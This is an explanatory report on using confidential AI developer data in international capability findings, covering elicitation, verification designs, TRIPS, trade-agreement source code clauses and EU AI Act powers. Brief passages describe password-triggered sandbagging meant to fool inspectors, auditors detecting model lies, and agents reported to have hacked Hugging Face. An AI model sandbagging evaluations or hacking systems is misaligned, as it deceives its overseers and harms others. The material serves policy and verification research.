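# Commercially confidential developer data in international findings of AI capability

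## What a capability finding needs from developers, and why they keep it secret

A capability finding is a formal conclusion by an international body that an AI model has or has not reached a stated level of ability. It would matter most under an agreement with a training trigger, the capability level at which the agreement requires training to stop or be limited. No international body yet makes binding findings of this kind. Chemical weapons inspectors, nuclear safeguards inspectors and trade panels use confidential company data to reach formal conclusions, and their practice is the closest guide available.

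The company that built the model would hold most of the evidence for a capability finding. Developer data is the non-public information an AI company holds about its models, such as architecture, training data, methods and internal evaluations. Much of it counts as a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes trade secrecy as the default protection for algorithms and source code. Inspectors would therefore need the files most likely to help a competitor, whose government may have a say in choosing the inspectors.

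Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that ties stronger security and deployment controls to stated capability levels (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). Regulators have used training compute as a stand-in for capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and a 2023 US executive order set reporting thresholds at 10²⁶. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found that most rely on compute thresholds, with suggested levels from 10²¹ upwards. *The Closing Window* (2026) also bases its plan for restraint on a compute ceiling.

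Compute limits are attractive because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, so an inspector can estimate training compute without learning much about how a model works. But a compute limit misses some of what states would fear. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that if states control only compute, progress continues through better data and algorithms. A capability trigger would catch those gains too, but it would open the company's methods to inspection. Scholefield and colleagues propose something close to a capability trigger. A compute threshold brings a model under oversight, auditors examine the model and the firm's security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes may pause development if the risks are unacceptable.

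The rest of the vocabulary comes mostly from trade law, arms inspection and securities law.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Undisclosed information | The term for trade secrets and protected regulatory data in the TRIPS Agreement, the intellectual property treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Managed access | Inspection in which the host may shield sensitive items if it still shows compliance by other means |
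| BCI and HSBI | Business confidential information and highly sensitive business information, the two protected tiers in the WTO aircraft disputes |
| Non-confidential summary | A version of protected evidence that gives its substance without the secret details |
| Adverse inference | A conclusion that withheld evidence would have counted against the party withholding it |
| National champion | A company whose success its government treats as a national interest |
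| Material non-public information | Information not yet public that a reasonable investor would consider important |

### Firm A's two scores

In a hypothetical case, Firm A, a company in State X, has an unreleased model. An agreement sets the training trigger at 60% on an agreed set of AI research tasks. Firm A has run an internal evaluation, meaning a test of a model's abilities that its developer runs and does not publish in full. The model scores 54% with a default setup and 66% with Firm A's own elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget used to get the best performance out of a model in a test. The model is the same both times, so the finding depends on a method that Firm A keeps secret.

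A gap of twelve points is not unusual. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of how the software around a model changes its score, cites scores of 33% and 62.2% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on a benchmark of software repair tasks under low and high elicitation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats its own results as a conservative lower bound because a more elaborate setup might have got more out of the models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

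Firm A's two scores are consistent with each other. A test shows what a model did with the help it got, so an honest score is a lower bound on the model's ability. An inspector needs only one sound result at or above 60% to find that the model has reached that level. Finding that it has not is much harder, because the inspector needs grounds to believe that no available prompt, tool or budget would raise the score to 60%.

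The two percentages alone cannot show whether the 66% is sound, because that depends on Firm A's secret method. The method might use more computing power than the agreement allows, give the model hints drawn from the answers, or keep only the best of many attempts. State X would have a strong reason to raise these doubts, since a finding against Firm A would halt its national champion, and a rival state would have a strong reason to dismiss them.

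Sampling error also matters. If the agreed set holds 200 independent tasks, the 95% margin around each score is about seven points, so a score of 54% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 61%, and a score of 66% with a true rate just above 59%. With 1,000 tasks, the margin shrinks to about three points and neither range crosses the line. Inspectors would therefore want task-by-task results and repeat runs as well as the headline figure.

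The drafters of the agreement could try to avoid the problem by specifying how capability is measured. If they prescribe a standard setup, the model scores 54% and Firm A keeps its method secret, but training continues on a model that Firm A can already get to 66%. If they require the best performance anyone can obtain within a fixed budget, the finding tracks real ability, but Firm A's method becomes the main evidence. Inspectors could also develop their own elicitation methods. These might reach 57% or 63%, and a firm that knew better prompts would have little reason to share them.

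### What each kind of developer data proves

Internal evaluation scores are the most direct evidence of capability and the least useful to a rival who wants to copy the model. They show how the model did on particular tasks in a particular configuration, but not what the result means. Scholefield and colleagues cite the argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A rival who saw Firm A's scores would learn how large its lead is, where the model is weak and perhaps when to expect a release, but not how to build it. That information would probably be out of date within months, once Firm A released the model or trained its successor.

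Elicitation methods are mostly short pieces of text and code, easy to steal and quick to use. A rival could try Firm A's prompts and tools on its own model within days, without paying for a new training run. An inspector can use them to check whether the 66% is genuine and whether anyone else can reproduce it. The head start they give is likely to be brief, because competitors run similar experiments and a method tuned to one model may work poorly on the next.

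Training compute alone is weak evidence of capability. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but this is an observed pattern, not a law. Compute is more useful for checking whether a company has declared all its models. If its chips did more work than the declared models account for, there may be a model that nobody has tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, calls this compute accounting and warns that it is technically hard to do well. A rival who knew both the compute and the score could work out how efficient Firm A's methods are, and so whether there is an algorithmic secret worth pursuing. The compute figure for one past run quickly becomes less sensitive. A country's total computing capacity probably stays sensitive for longer, because it affects what the country could train next.

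A model's architecture, the design of its network, is best considered together with the algorithms that train it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call algorithm code plausibly the most sensitive item a developer would have to declare, because it embodies so many of the developer's discoveries. Inspectors can read a test score without the code, but they need it when the score may be rigged. Harack and colleagues describe training code that makes a model underperform unless the query contains a password. Such a model could score below its true ability for an inspector and still work at full strength for its owner.

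The evidence is mixed on how long an algorithmic secret lasts. Harack and colleagues suggest a registry from which algorithms might become public after a few years, presuming that competitors will have caught up by then. Scher reports that around half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) provide. A rival that learns an idea can therefore often test it with little computing capacity, though many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law do not stop expertise from moving when researchers change jobs. However, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) allows that a frontier company may keep some innovations from spreading because they depend on its own combination of models, hardware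 and software. A few years seems a fair estimate for know-how that depends on the whole company, but is probably too long for an idea that one person can take to a new employer.

Training data helps an inspector answer a narrower question, whether the model saw the test beforehand. If the agreed research tasks, or close copies, were in Firm A's training set, the 66% reflects memory as well as skill. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* notes that newer models may have trained on public problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The data is poor evidence of general ability because there is no standard way to score its quality. It would be directly useful to a rival, since a data set can be copied perfectly and used to train several generations of models, so it is probably one of the longer-lived secrets on the list.

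Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they are in effect the model itself. They are the best evidence because whoever holds them can rerun any test with any elicitation. A rival that obtained them would have Firm A's product without the cost of training it, and could strip out its safeguards. The commercial advantage lasts only until competitors have something as good, but the security harm can continue indefinitely because nobody can recall a copy. Even letting outsiders only send questions and read answers leaks some information. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists earlier work in which researchers used such access to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data and distil a frontier model, that is, train a cheaper imitation on its answers.

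### Commercial secrets, intelligence and hazardous detail

Commercial value is only one reason for secrecy. Some of what inspectors might see belongs to governments, and some of it is dangerous for anyone to have.

| | Who owns it | Whom disclosure harms | Who may waive protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial secret | The company, or a supplier that licensed the material to it | The company and its investors | The owner |
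| Classified intelligence | The state whose agency produced it | That state, its sources and its allies | The government that classified it |
| Hazardous technical detail | Often nobody; several parties may know it independently | The public, in any country | No single party, since consent does not remove the danger |

In practice, the classes differ in whether the developer can waive secrecy. Firm A can show inspectors its prompts, unless State X has placed them under its own controls, but it cannot release an intelligence assessment that State X shared with it. Hazardous detail remains dangerous even if its release is permitted, and the inspectors' own papers can pose the same problem. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that a test of a model's insight into biological weapons may itself have to contain such knowledge. The classes also need different levels of protection. Harack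 considers the security features of current AI chips probably good enough for commercial models but unsafe to rely on for state secrets.

One document can contain material from every class. Suppose Firm A's internal report on its model gives the two scores and the elicitation scripts in the main text. An annex reproduces the model's answers to questions about pathogens, and another page summarises a warning from State X's intelligence service about attempts to steal the weights. Firm A's consent is enough to disclose only the main text. Someone has to split the report before the inspectors read it, and the inspectors have to trust whoever does it.

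A single asset can also fall under several bodies of law. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that privacy law limits access to some data sets, trade secret protection constrains what companies can share widely, and export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. Export controls could be the most awkward of these for an international inspectorate, because many of its staff would be foreign nationals in any country they visited.

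### What the verification studies would leave with the developer

Research on how to check AI agreements has grown quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures in eight detailed proposals, and a single source can list up to a hundred measures. Much of this work assumes from the start that checks must protect company secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability to attest to claims about AI systems, including evaluation results, without compromising the systems' security or proprietary information.

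*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates confirming that a model was developed as its developer claims from confirming its evaluation results. A capability finding rests mainly on the results and on assurance that the inspectors tested the right model. It does not ordinarily require the architecture, code or training data, so Firm A could keep these to itself unless a specific doubt arose. The weights could stay on guarded machines while inspectors ran tests on them. Baker and colleagues also want checks for undeclared computing, because without them a company could submit a weak model and hide a strong one.

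*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), names the main difficulties in evaluating another country's models: getting the correct model, keeping the process secure for both parties and having tests that work. Secrecy affects the first two. Better security would not fix a bad test, and MIRI's *Summary* of the study states that in 2026 AI capabilities still outpace evaluators' ability to test them.

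Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the states would build and guard together, for the security of both parties. The developer's model and the inspectors' tests would go in, and only the results would come out. The tests would also stay secret, because a developer who knows the questions can train its model for them. Cryptographic methods might also let a developer prove some facts, such as which model produced a score, without disclosing the data behind them.

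In that design, the developer keeps the model secret and the inspector keeps the test secret. This suits Firm A badly, because the decisive part of the test, the elicitation, belongs to the developer. The neutral centre could still host a run in which Firm A brings its method in sealed form, the inspectors supply fresh tasks, and the result is 66%. Fresh tasks would deal with leaked answers, and the inspectors could measure the computing power from outside. But someone would probably have to read the method to rule out subtler tricks.

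Harack and colleagues face the same obstacle with algorithm code. They think automated checks should catch obvious evasion but may not be enough alone. Even a narrow query about the code reveals something, and a long enough series of them would reveal a good deal. They would use human readers sparingly and let the developer refuse a check that exposes too much. Scher would have an AI system screen code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what is relevant to compliance, so that human inspectors never see proprietary details. The inspectors would then have to trust that the review ran whenever it should have and that nobody had manipulated the AI system.

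*Frontier AI Auditing* would have developers disclose more, and sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation, which is Firm A's situation. At the next level, they can reproduce the company's internal evaluations. Deeper access may include weights and internal activations, and auditors should also see compute records, internal risk assessments and decision logs. The highest level is meant to withstand a well-resourced party determined to cheat. It may be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China, but the paper judges it infeasible today. A body ruling on Firm A now could hope to have the company's tests reproduced, but it would have much less protection against deliberate concealment than arms control usually demands.

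The same study suggests making such access tolerable through monitored devices, work on company premises and the "clean rooms" that firms use in mergers, where a separate team reads sensitive files and stays out of commercial decisions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that the case for unrestricted access is clearest for structural information, roughly how a company is organised, and warns that wider access to weights and training pipelines creates its own security risks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require its agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and would make staff who leak them liable to criminal penalties.

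How much an auditor must see also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into a model they could look, how many queries they had and how large they were. Internal access was decisive for detecting a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For catching lies by four large language models, one layer of internal readings was crucial and deeper access added little. For estimating a bias between two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than greater access. Goyal and colleagues conclude that these resources can partly substitute for one another, so a firm unwilling to open its model might offer more queries and computing time instead. None of these tasks measures capability, and how much of one resource would make up for a lack of another in a case like Firm A's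 is unknown. Still, the result on substituted responses is a reason to distrust scores that inspectors obtain only through the company's own interface.

Practice in 2026 lags behind these designs. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Goyal and colleagues, the three had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

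Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that outside evaluators should have editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that both sought significant control over what evaluators may publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. The talks covered having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. For Firm A the overlap is complete, because the method it most wants to protect is the one that takes its model past 60%.

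## Treaty duties to protect undisclosed information

Firm A's elicitation method already has some protection under international law. Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement obliges WTO members, including the United States and China, to protect trade secrets and certain data that companies submit to regulators. In slides marking thirty years of TRIPS, 't Hoen (2025) notes that earlier international intellectual property law did not explicitly cover either.

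Article 39.1 makes this protection part of the duty to prevent unfair competition under Article 10bis of the Paris Convention, an older treaty on industrial property. 't Hoen explains that this duty concerns acts of competition contrary to honest practices in industrial or commercial matters. Article 39 therefore gives Firm A less protection than a patent would, since a rival may not bribe an employee for Firm A's method but may work it out independently.

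### The trade secret test in Article 39.2

Article 39.2, in the WTO's official text, protects information that meets three conditions. It must be secret, meaning that it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with such information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. That person must be able to stop others from disclosing, acquiring or using the information without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". Under a footnote, such conduct includes at least breach of contract, breach of confidence and inducing a breach. It also includes acquiring information that someone else obtained in these ways, if the acquirer knew this or was grossly negligent in not knowing.

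A model's architecture meets the test fairly easily. Researchers have published most of the components of a modern network, but Article 39.2 also protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of components, so Firm A's combination can be secret even if every part is familiar. Article 39 protects the design only while it is secret, so the protection ends once the design is common knowledge among AI researchers.

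Many of the documents in Firm A's training data may be on the public web, but its selection of them, its cleaning methods and the proportions in which it mixes its sources are not. It is less clear whether Firm A has the data lawfully within its control. If it copied books without permission, a court might decide that it does not lawfully control those copies, even though the recipe for the mixture is still its own. If it licensed some of the data, the supplier also has a claim to secrecy.

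Internal evaluation results usually qualify for protection, since competitors would value them. If Firm A publishes a headline score, it loses protection for that number but not for the task-by-task results behind it. Firm A still takes reasonable steps to keep those results secret if it shows them to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, but it fails to do so if it leaves them on an open server.

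An unfavourable result such as Firm A's 66% is harder to classify, because it harms the company mainly by crossing the training trigger. Firm A could argue that the score has commercial value because it is secret, since a company that may continue training is worth more than one that must stop. The text requires only commercial value, and a bad result can contain know-how, as when a record of failed experiments saves a rival from repeating them. But Article 39 protects against unfair competition, and the harm to Firm A would come from its legal obligations, not from a competitor's use of the number. If avoiding a legal duty counted as commercial value, companies could claim trade secrecy for evidence of their own violations. The better reading is probably that the elicitation method and detailed results are trade secrets, while the bare fact that the model passed 60% has a much weaker claim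 to protection.

### Test data under Article 39.3

Article 39.3 covers test and other data that a government requires before it approves the sale of a pharmaceutical or agricultural chemical product. The product must use a new chemical entity, the data must be undisclosed, and producing the data must have taken considerable effort. Clinical trial results for a new drug are the standard example.

Governments must protect such data against both unfair commercial use and disclosure. Only the duty against disclosure has exceptions. A government may disclose the data if this is necessary to protect the public, or if it has taken steps to ensure that nobody makes unfair commercial use of it. A regulator could therefore publish trial results that show a drug is dangerous, but it would still have to protect them against unfair commercial use by competitors. Regulators face a similar choice when deciding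 whether to publish pesticide safety studies.

None of this directly applies to AI evaluations. A model is not a drug or a pesticide and contains no new chemical entity. A capability finding would also decide whether a company may continue training, not whether it may sell a product. If Firm A's model designed a new drug, the drug's trial data could fall under Article 39.3, but the tests of the model would not. For those, Firm A would have to rely on the general rule in Article 39.2, which has no express exception for protecting the public.

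### The dispute over data exclusivity

Governments have long disagreed about what "unfair commercial use" in Article 39.3 means. The main case is a regulator relying on the original company's trials to approve a generic copy of its drug, so that the generic manufacturer does not have to repeat them. Data exclusivity bars the regulator from doing this for a fixed number of years unless the original company consents. *TRIPS and disclosure of clinical information* describes exclusivity as a separate form of intellectual property that exists in many jurisdictions and often stops medical agencies from disclosing the data.

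The United States and research-based drug companies have argued that Article 39.3 requires exclusivity. Trials are expensive, and a competitor that benefits from them without paying has an unfair advantage even if it never sees the data. Article 39.3 would also add little to Article 39.2 if it barred only theft and leaks.

Many developing countries and health campaigners think Article 39.3 of TRIPS bars only dishonest use of test data. On this view, a regulator that consults a file it already holds is not selling anything, so its reliance on the trials is not commercial use. TRIPS also sets no period of exclusivity for test data, although Article 38 specifies at least ten years of protection for the layouts of computer chips. The drafting history supports the same reading, because negotiators dropped a 1990 draft provision that would have barred regulators from relying on the data for a reasonable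 time, generally no less than five years. This narrower reading seems stronger, though many countries now grant exclusivity under their own laws or later trade agreements.

The same disagreement could arise over AI inspections. Suppose inspectors learn Firm A's elicitation method and want to try it on a model from its competitor, Firm B. A rule like data exclusivity would require Firm A's consent, while a rule against dishonest use would let the inspectors go ahead as long as they did not give the method to Firm B. The case for exclusivity is weaker here than for drugs, because a generic manufacturer gains from the regulator's reliance on earlier trials, while Firm B could only lose from a more thorough test. If inspectors could not reuse methods, a company with poor elicitation would be more likely to stay under the trigger than a company with good elicitation and an equally capable model.

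### Whether a state may pass the data to an AI body

Article 39 binds WTO members. An international AI body would not be one, so it could disclose Firm A's method without itself breaching TRIPS. Article 1.3, reproduced in LawNet's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*, requires each member to give the treaty's protection to the nationals of other members. Firm A therefore gets no help from TRIPS if its own government, State X, passes on its secrets. It would have to rely on national law, perhaps including a constitutional claim that the state had taken its property. Firm A could not bring a WTO case itself even against a foreign government, because Article 64 sends disputes through the WTO's procedure between governments. State X would have to complain on its behalf.

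TRIPS matters more if another government has the data. Suppose Firm A trains its model in a data centre in State Y, whose regulator obtains the elicitation method and sends it to the AI body without Firm A's consent. Whether State Y breaches Article 39 probably depends on how it got the method. If a statute required Firm A to submit the method and openly provided for the transfer, it is hard to call the transfer a dishonest commercial practice, because State Y has broken no promise and is not using the method to compete.

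If the regulator promised that only its own staff would read the file, however, sending it abroad would look like a breach of confidence, which the footnote to Article 39.2 lists as contrary to honest commercial practices. State Y could reply that regulators do not engage in commercial practices. That reply would be less convincing if State Y had an AI company of its own that competed with Firm A and people with ties to that company worked for the AI body.

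Other parts of TRIPS suggest that its drafters accepted compelled disclosure with safeguards. Article 43 lets courts in intellectual property cases order a party to produce evidence, subject where appropriate to conditions that protect confidential information. Because these provisions concern lawsuits rather than inspections, they support State Y only by analogy. Still, a transfer with a clear legal basis, a limited purpose and enforceable confidentiality rules would probably comply with Article 39.

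Article 39 would be most useful to Firm A after a leak. If a company in State Y acquired the method from an inspector and knew where it came from, State Y would have to give Firm A a legal way to stop the company from using it. State Y could breach TRIPS if it gave everyone who handled the inspectors' files, including competitors, complete immunity from suit.

### The security exception in Article 73

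Article 73 could excuse a transfer that would otherwise breach Article 39, but it fits routine inspections poorly. Article 73(b) lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to fissionable materials, relates to traffic in arms or military supplies, or takes place in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Sending an elicitation method to inspectors is not traffic in arms on any ordinary reading, so State Y could rely on Article 73(b) only in such an emergency.

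States disagree about who decides whether a treaty's national security exception applies. The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Third Party Submission* (2019) argued that each member has the right to determine for itself what its essential security interests require. Afronomicslaw's *Can States Invoke the National Security Exception in the TRIPS Agreement* (2020) notes that some states had long held that the WTO had no power to rule on such exceptions. In 2019, however, a WTO panel ruled on the equivalent exception in the main treaty on trade in goods, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on transit. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, but left Russia more freedom to judge what its security required.

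Slaw's *WTO National Security Exception Strike Two* (2020) describes how another panel applied that approach to TRIPS in a case between Qatar and Saudi Arabia. According to the American Society of International Law's commentary *New WTO Ruling on National Security in Qatar-Saudi Arabia Case*, Qatar claimed that Saudi measures had prevented beIN, a Qatari business, from getting lawyers, and that Saudi Arabia had failed to prosecute a Saudi infringer. The panel accepted that the collapse in relations between the two countries was an emergency. It excused the measures that kept beIN from getting lawyers, but not the failure to prosecute, because it saw no plausible link between that failure and Saudi security. Saudi Arabia appealed and the WTO's members never adopted the report, so the ruling is persuasive at most.

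If later panels follow this approach, State Y could not invoke Article 73(b) just because it regards AI as important to its security. It would need a real crisis and a plausible reason why sending the data would help. An inspection both states had agreed to in peacetime would not qualify, but a sudden warning that Firm A's model was about to cause serious harm abroad might. The second case is less certain because the panels developed their approach in disputes between hostile governments, not in response to a dangerous technology.

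Article 73(c) would be a firmer basis if the UN Security Council ordered states to hand over the data, because it covers action under UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security, though the United States and China can each veto such an order. State X might prefer Article 73(a), under which a member need not furnish information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. But Article 73 limits only what TRIPS requires, so it would not entitle State X to withhold evidence that a separate AI agreement obliged it to provide.

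### Source code clauses in trade agreements

Many recent trade agreements restrict governments' power to demand source code. One example is the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), published by Global Affairs Canada as *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. Under Article 19.16, a party may not require access to source code owned by a person of another party, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software in its territory. Regulators and courts may still require a company to provide the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action" or court case, as long as they guard against unauthorised disclosure. Under a footnote, providing the code in this way does not harm its status as a trade secret if the owner claims that status.

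An AI agreement would fit this clause only partly. A rule that a company must open its files before it can continue training is not obviously a condition for selling or using software, although it would become one if states banned the products of companies that refused. The exception covers a regulatory body "of a Party", and an international inspectorate is not one. A national regulator could collect the code and pass it on, but Firm A might object that the transfer was an unauthorised disclosure.

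It is also unclear how much developer data counts as source code. The scripts that run Firm A's elicitation method probably do, but a prompt in ordinary English and the model weights probably do not. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), published by the trade association ICPA, notes that Article 19.16 does not expressly address model weights or training data, and that no panel has completed a report under the digital trade chapter. In July 2026 the United States declined to renew the USMCA in its current form, which triggered annual reviews, but the chapter still bound all three countries in October. ICPA suggests that the reviews might produce a side letter on source code and model weights, though it found no proposed text.

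The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) has a narrower ban. Article 14.17, as it appears in the Belt and Road Portal's *Electronic Commerce*, applies only to mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, so it would not cover an unreleased model like Firm A's. Once Firm A sold the model widely, however, a regulator would find it harder to obtain the source code than under the USMCA, because Article 14.17 has no general exception for investigations. A government may require a company to modify its code to comply with the law, but the article does not expressly let the government read the code to check compliance. The chapter also excludes information that a government holds and measures related to such information, including its collection. This exclusion would help a state pass on data it already had. A panel would probably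 not extend it to every new demand for source code, because the ban would then have very little effect.

Article 207 of the EU's trade agreement with the United Kingdom goes further, barring either side from requiring access to source code whether or not access is a condition of entering the market. The exceptions cover courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect users' safety online, which may not include inspectors concerned with a model still in training. This ban has already influenced AI law. Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, a newsletter that quotes EURACTIV, reports that in April 2021 the European Commission's trade department asked for the draft AI Act to drop references to "full" access to source code and to bind those who received the code to confidentiality. The Commission made all the requested changes.

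The United States has also concluded ten reciprocal trade agreements with partners including Malaysia, Indonesia, Argentina and Taiwan. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, reproduces their terms. The partners may not make US companies provide access to technology, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. "Other proprietary knowledge" could easily cover weights, training data and prompts. The exception for regulators mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. Read literally, the exception would let a Malaysian regulator investigating a US developer demand the training code but not the model's weights, which are better evidence of what the model can do. Each agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures.

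Even where regulators have an exception, it may not allow routine checks. *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) argues that the exceptions in that agreement are reactive, allowing access once a case or investigation has begun but not directly giving regulators standing authority to test high-risk systems before deployment or audit them periodically. This may be too pessimistic, because the exceptions include inspections and examinations, and neither word implies a suspected violation. Kushe's concern has more force under the USMCA, which uses the word "specific", so an inspector who wanted to visit every large developer twice a year would have to defend each visit as a specific inspection.

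Irion (2022) examines how source code clauses could also limit independent audits and access to the interfaces outsiders use to test a system's responses. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) warns against settling these rules before anyone knows how much developers will need to disclose for effective audits. It recommends removing the clauses or revising them to protect trade secrets while allowing oversight of AI.

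### Clauses an AI agreement would need

An AI agreement could avoid most of these conflicts if its drafters dealt with them expressly. It would need clauses along the following lines:

- Developers consent to the transfer of specified data to the AI body as a condition of permission to train large models. Article 39.2 concerns disclosure without consent, so this removes the main TRIPS objection. The US reciprocal agreements would need a matching exception, because they restrict such conditions.
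- The body and its staff may use the data only to make and review capability findings. They owe enforceable duties of confidentiality, since TRIPS does not bind them.
- Giving data to the body does not end its status as a trade secret, and counts as consistent with reasonable steps to keep it secret.
- Inspectors may use one company's elicitation method to test another company's model, but may not reveal the method to the second company.
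- The parties treat the body as a regulatory body under their source code clauses, and treat its routine visits as specific inspections. The exception extends to weights, training data, prompts and evaluation results.
- Each party gives developers a legal remedy against anyone who knowingly acquires or uses leaked data.
- The body may disclose protected data where this is necessary to protect the public, as Article 39.3 allows for drugs and pesticides.
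- Any right to withhold evidence on security grounds appears in the AI agreement itself, with its own limits. A party may not rely on Article 73 of TRIPS instead.
- If the AI agreement conflicts with a trade agreement, the AI agreement prevails between states that are party to both.

The last clause would not affect the rights of states that stayed out. If State X did not join, it could still complain at the WTO that State Y had passed on Firm A's secrets, and enforce any source code clause that State Y had accepted. State Y would then need a waiver from the WTO's members and an amendment or side letter to its trade agreement with State X. State X would have little reason to agree to either while the inspectors' main target was its national champion.

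## National law on compelled disclosure by AI developers

An international AI body would probably have no power to search a developer's offices or fine the developer for refusing to cooperate. It would have to ask a national or EU authority to collect the developer's data, and it could receive only what that authority may lawfully demand and pass on. The EU's AI Act includes such powers. In the United States, the main legal question is whether forcing a company to reveal a trade secret counts as taking its property.

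### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a model's provider to hand over the documentation the Act obliges it to keep, plus any other information necessary to assess its compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline.

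That documentation already contains much of what a capability finding would need. Annex XI of the Act requires it to cover the model's architecture, training methods, data and training compute. For models with systemic risk, it must also include a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results. If Firm A sold its model in the EU, the Commission could argue that a detailed description must include the elicitation method behind the 66%. If that argument failed, the Commission could still ask for the method as other necessary information.

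Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself. It may do so to assess compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, and may request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, but this wording seems broad enough to include them.

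A provider cannot refuse a request for information or model access on grounds of trade secrecy. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a provider that withholds information, supplies misleading information or denies access to its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can argue before the EU courts that a demand goes further than necessary. In competition cases, those courts have let companies refuse to admit an infringement but have not let them withhold existing documents, and they would probably treat AI developers the same way.

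If the Commission made a request on behalf of an international body, Firm A's best objection would be to the request's purpose. The Commission's powers under Articles 91 and 92 are meant for checking compliance with the AI Act and investigating systemic risks in the EU. Unless EU law adopted the training trigger, Firm A could argue that a score on another body's test is irrelevant to both. The Commission could reasonably reply that a model that is very good at AI research may itself pose a systemic risk.

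### The confidentiality duty in Article 78

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion protects the developer, but a state that disputes a capability finding a year later may be unable to examine the original evidence.

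The duty is subject to the exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, one of which covers people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. Authorities may still exchange information with one another and issue warnings.

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries with which they have adequate confidentiality arrangements. An international inspectorate is not a country's regulator, so the provision does not clearly cover it. The EU could solve this by joining the international AI agreement, because the EU's agreements bind its institutions and prevail over its ordinary legislation. Otherwise, the AI Office might have to test the model itself and report only its conclusion, which rival states would have to take on trust.

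### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

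Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the European Commission's requests for information from AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop humans or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

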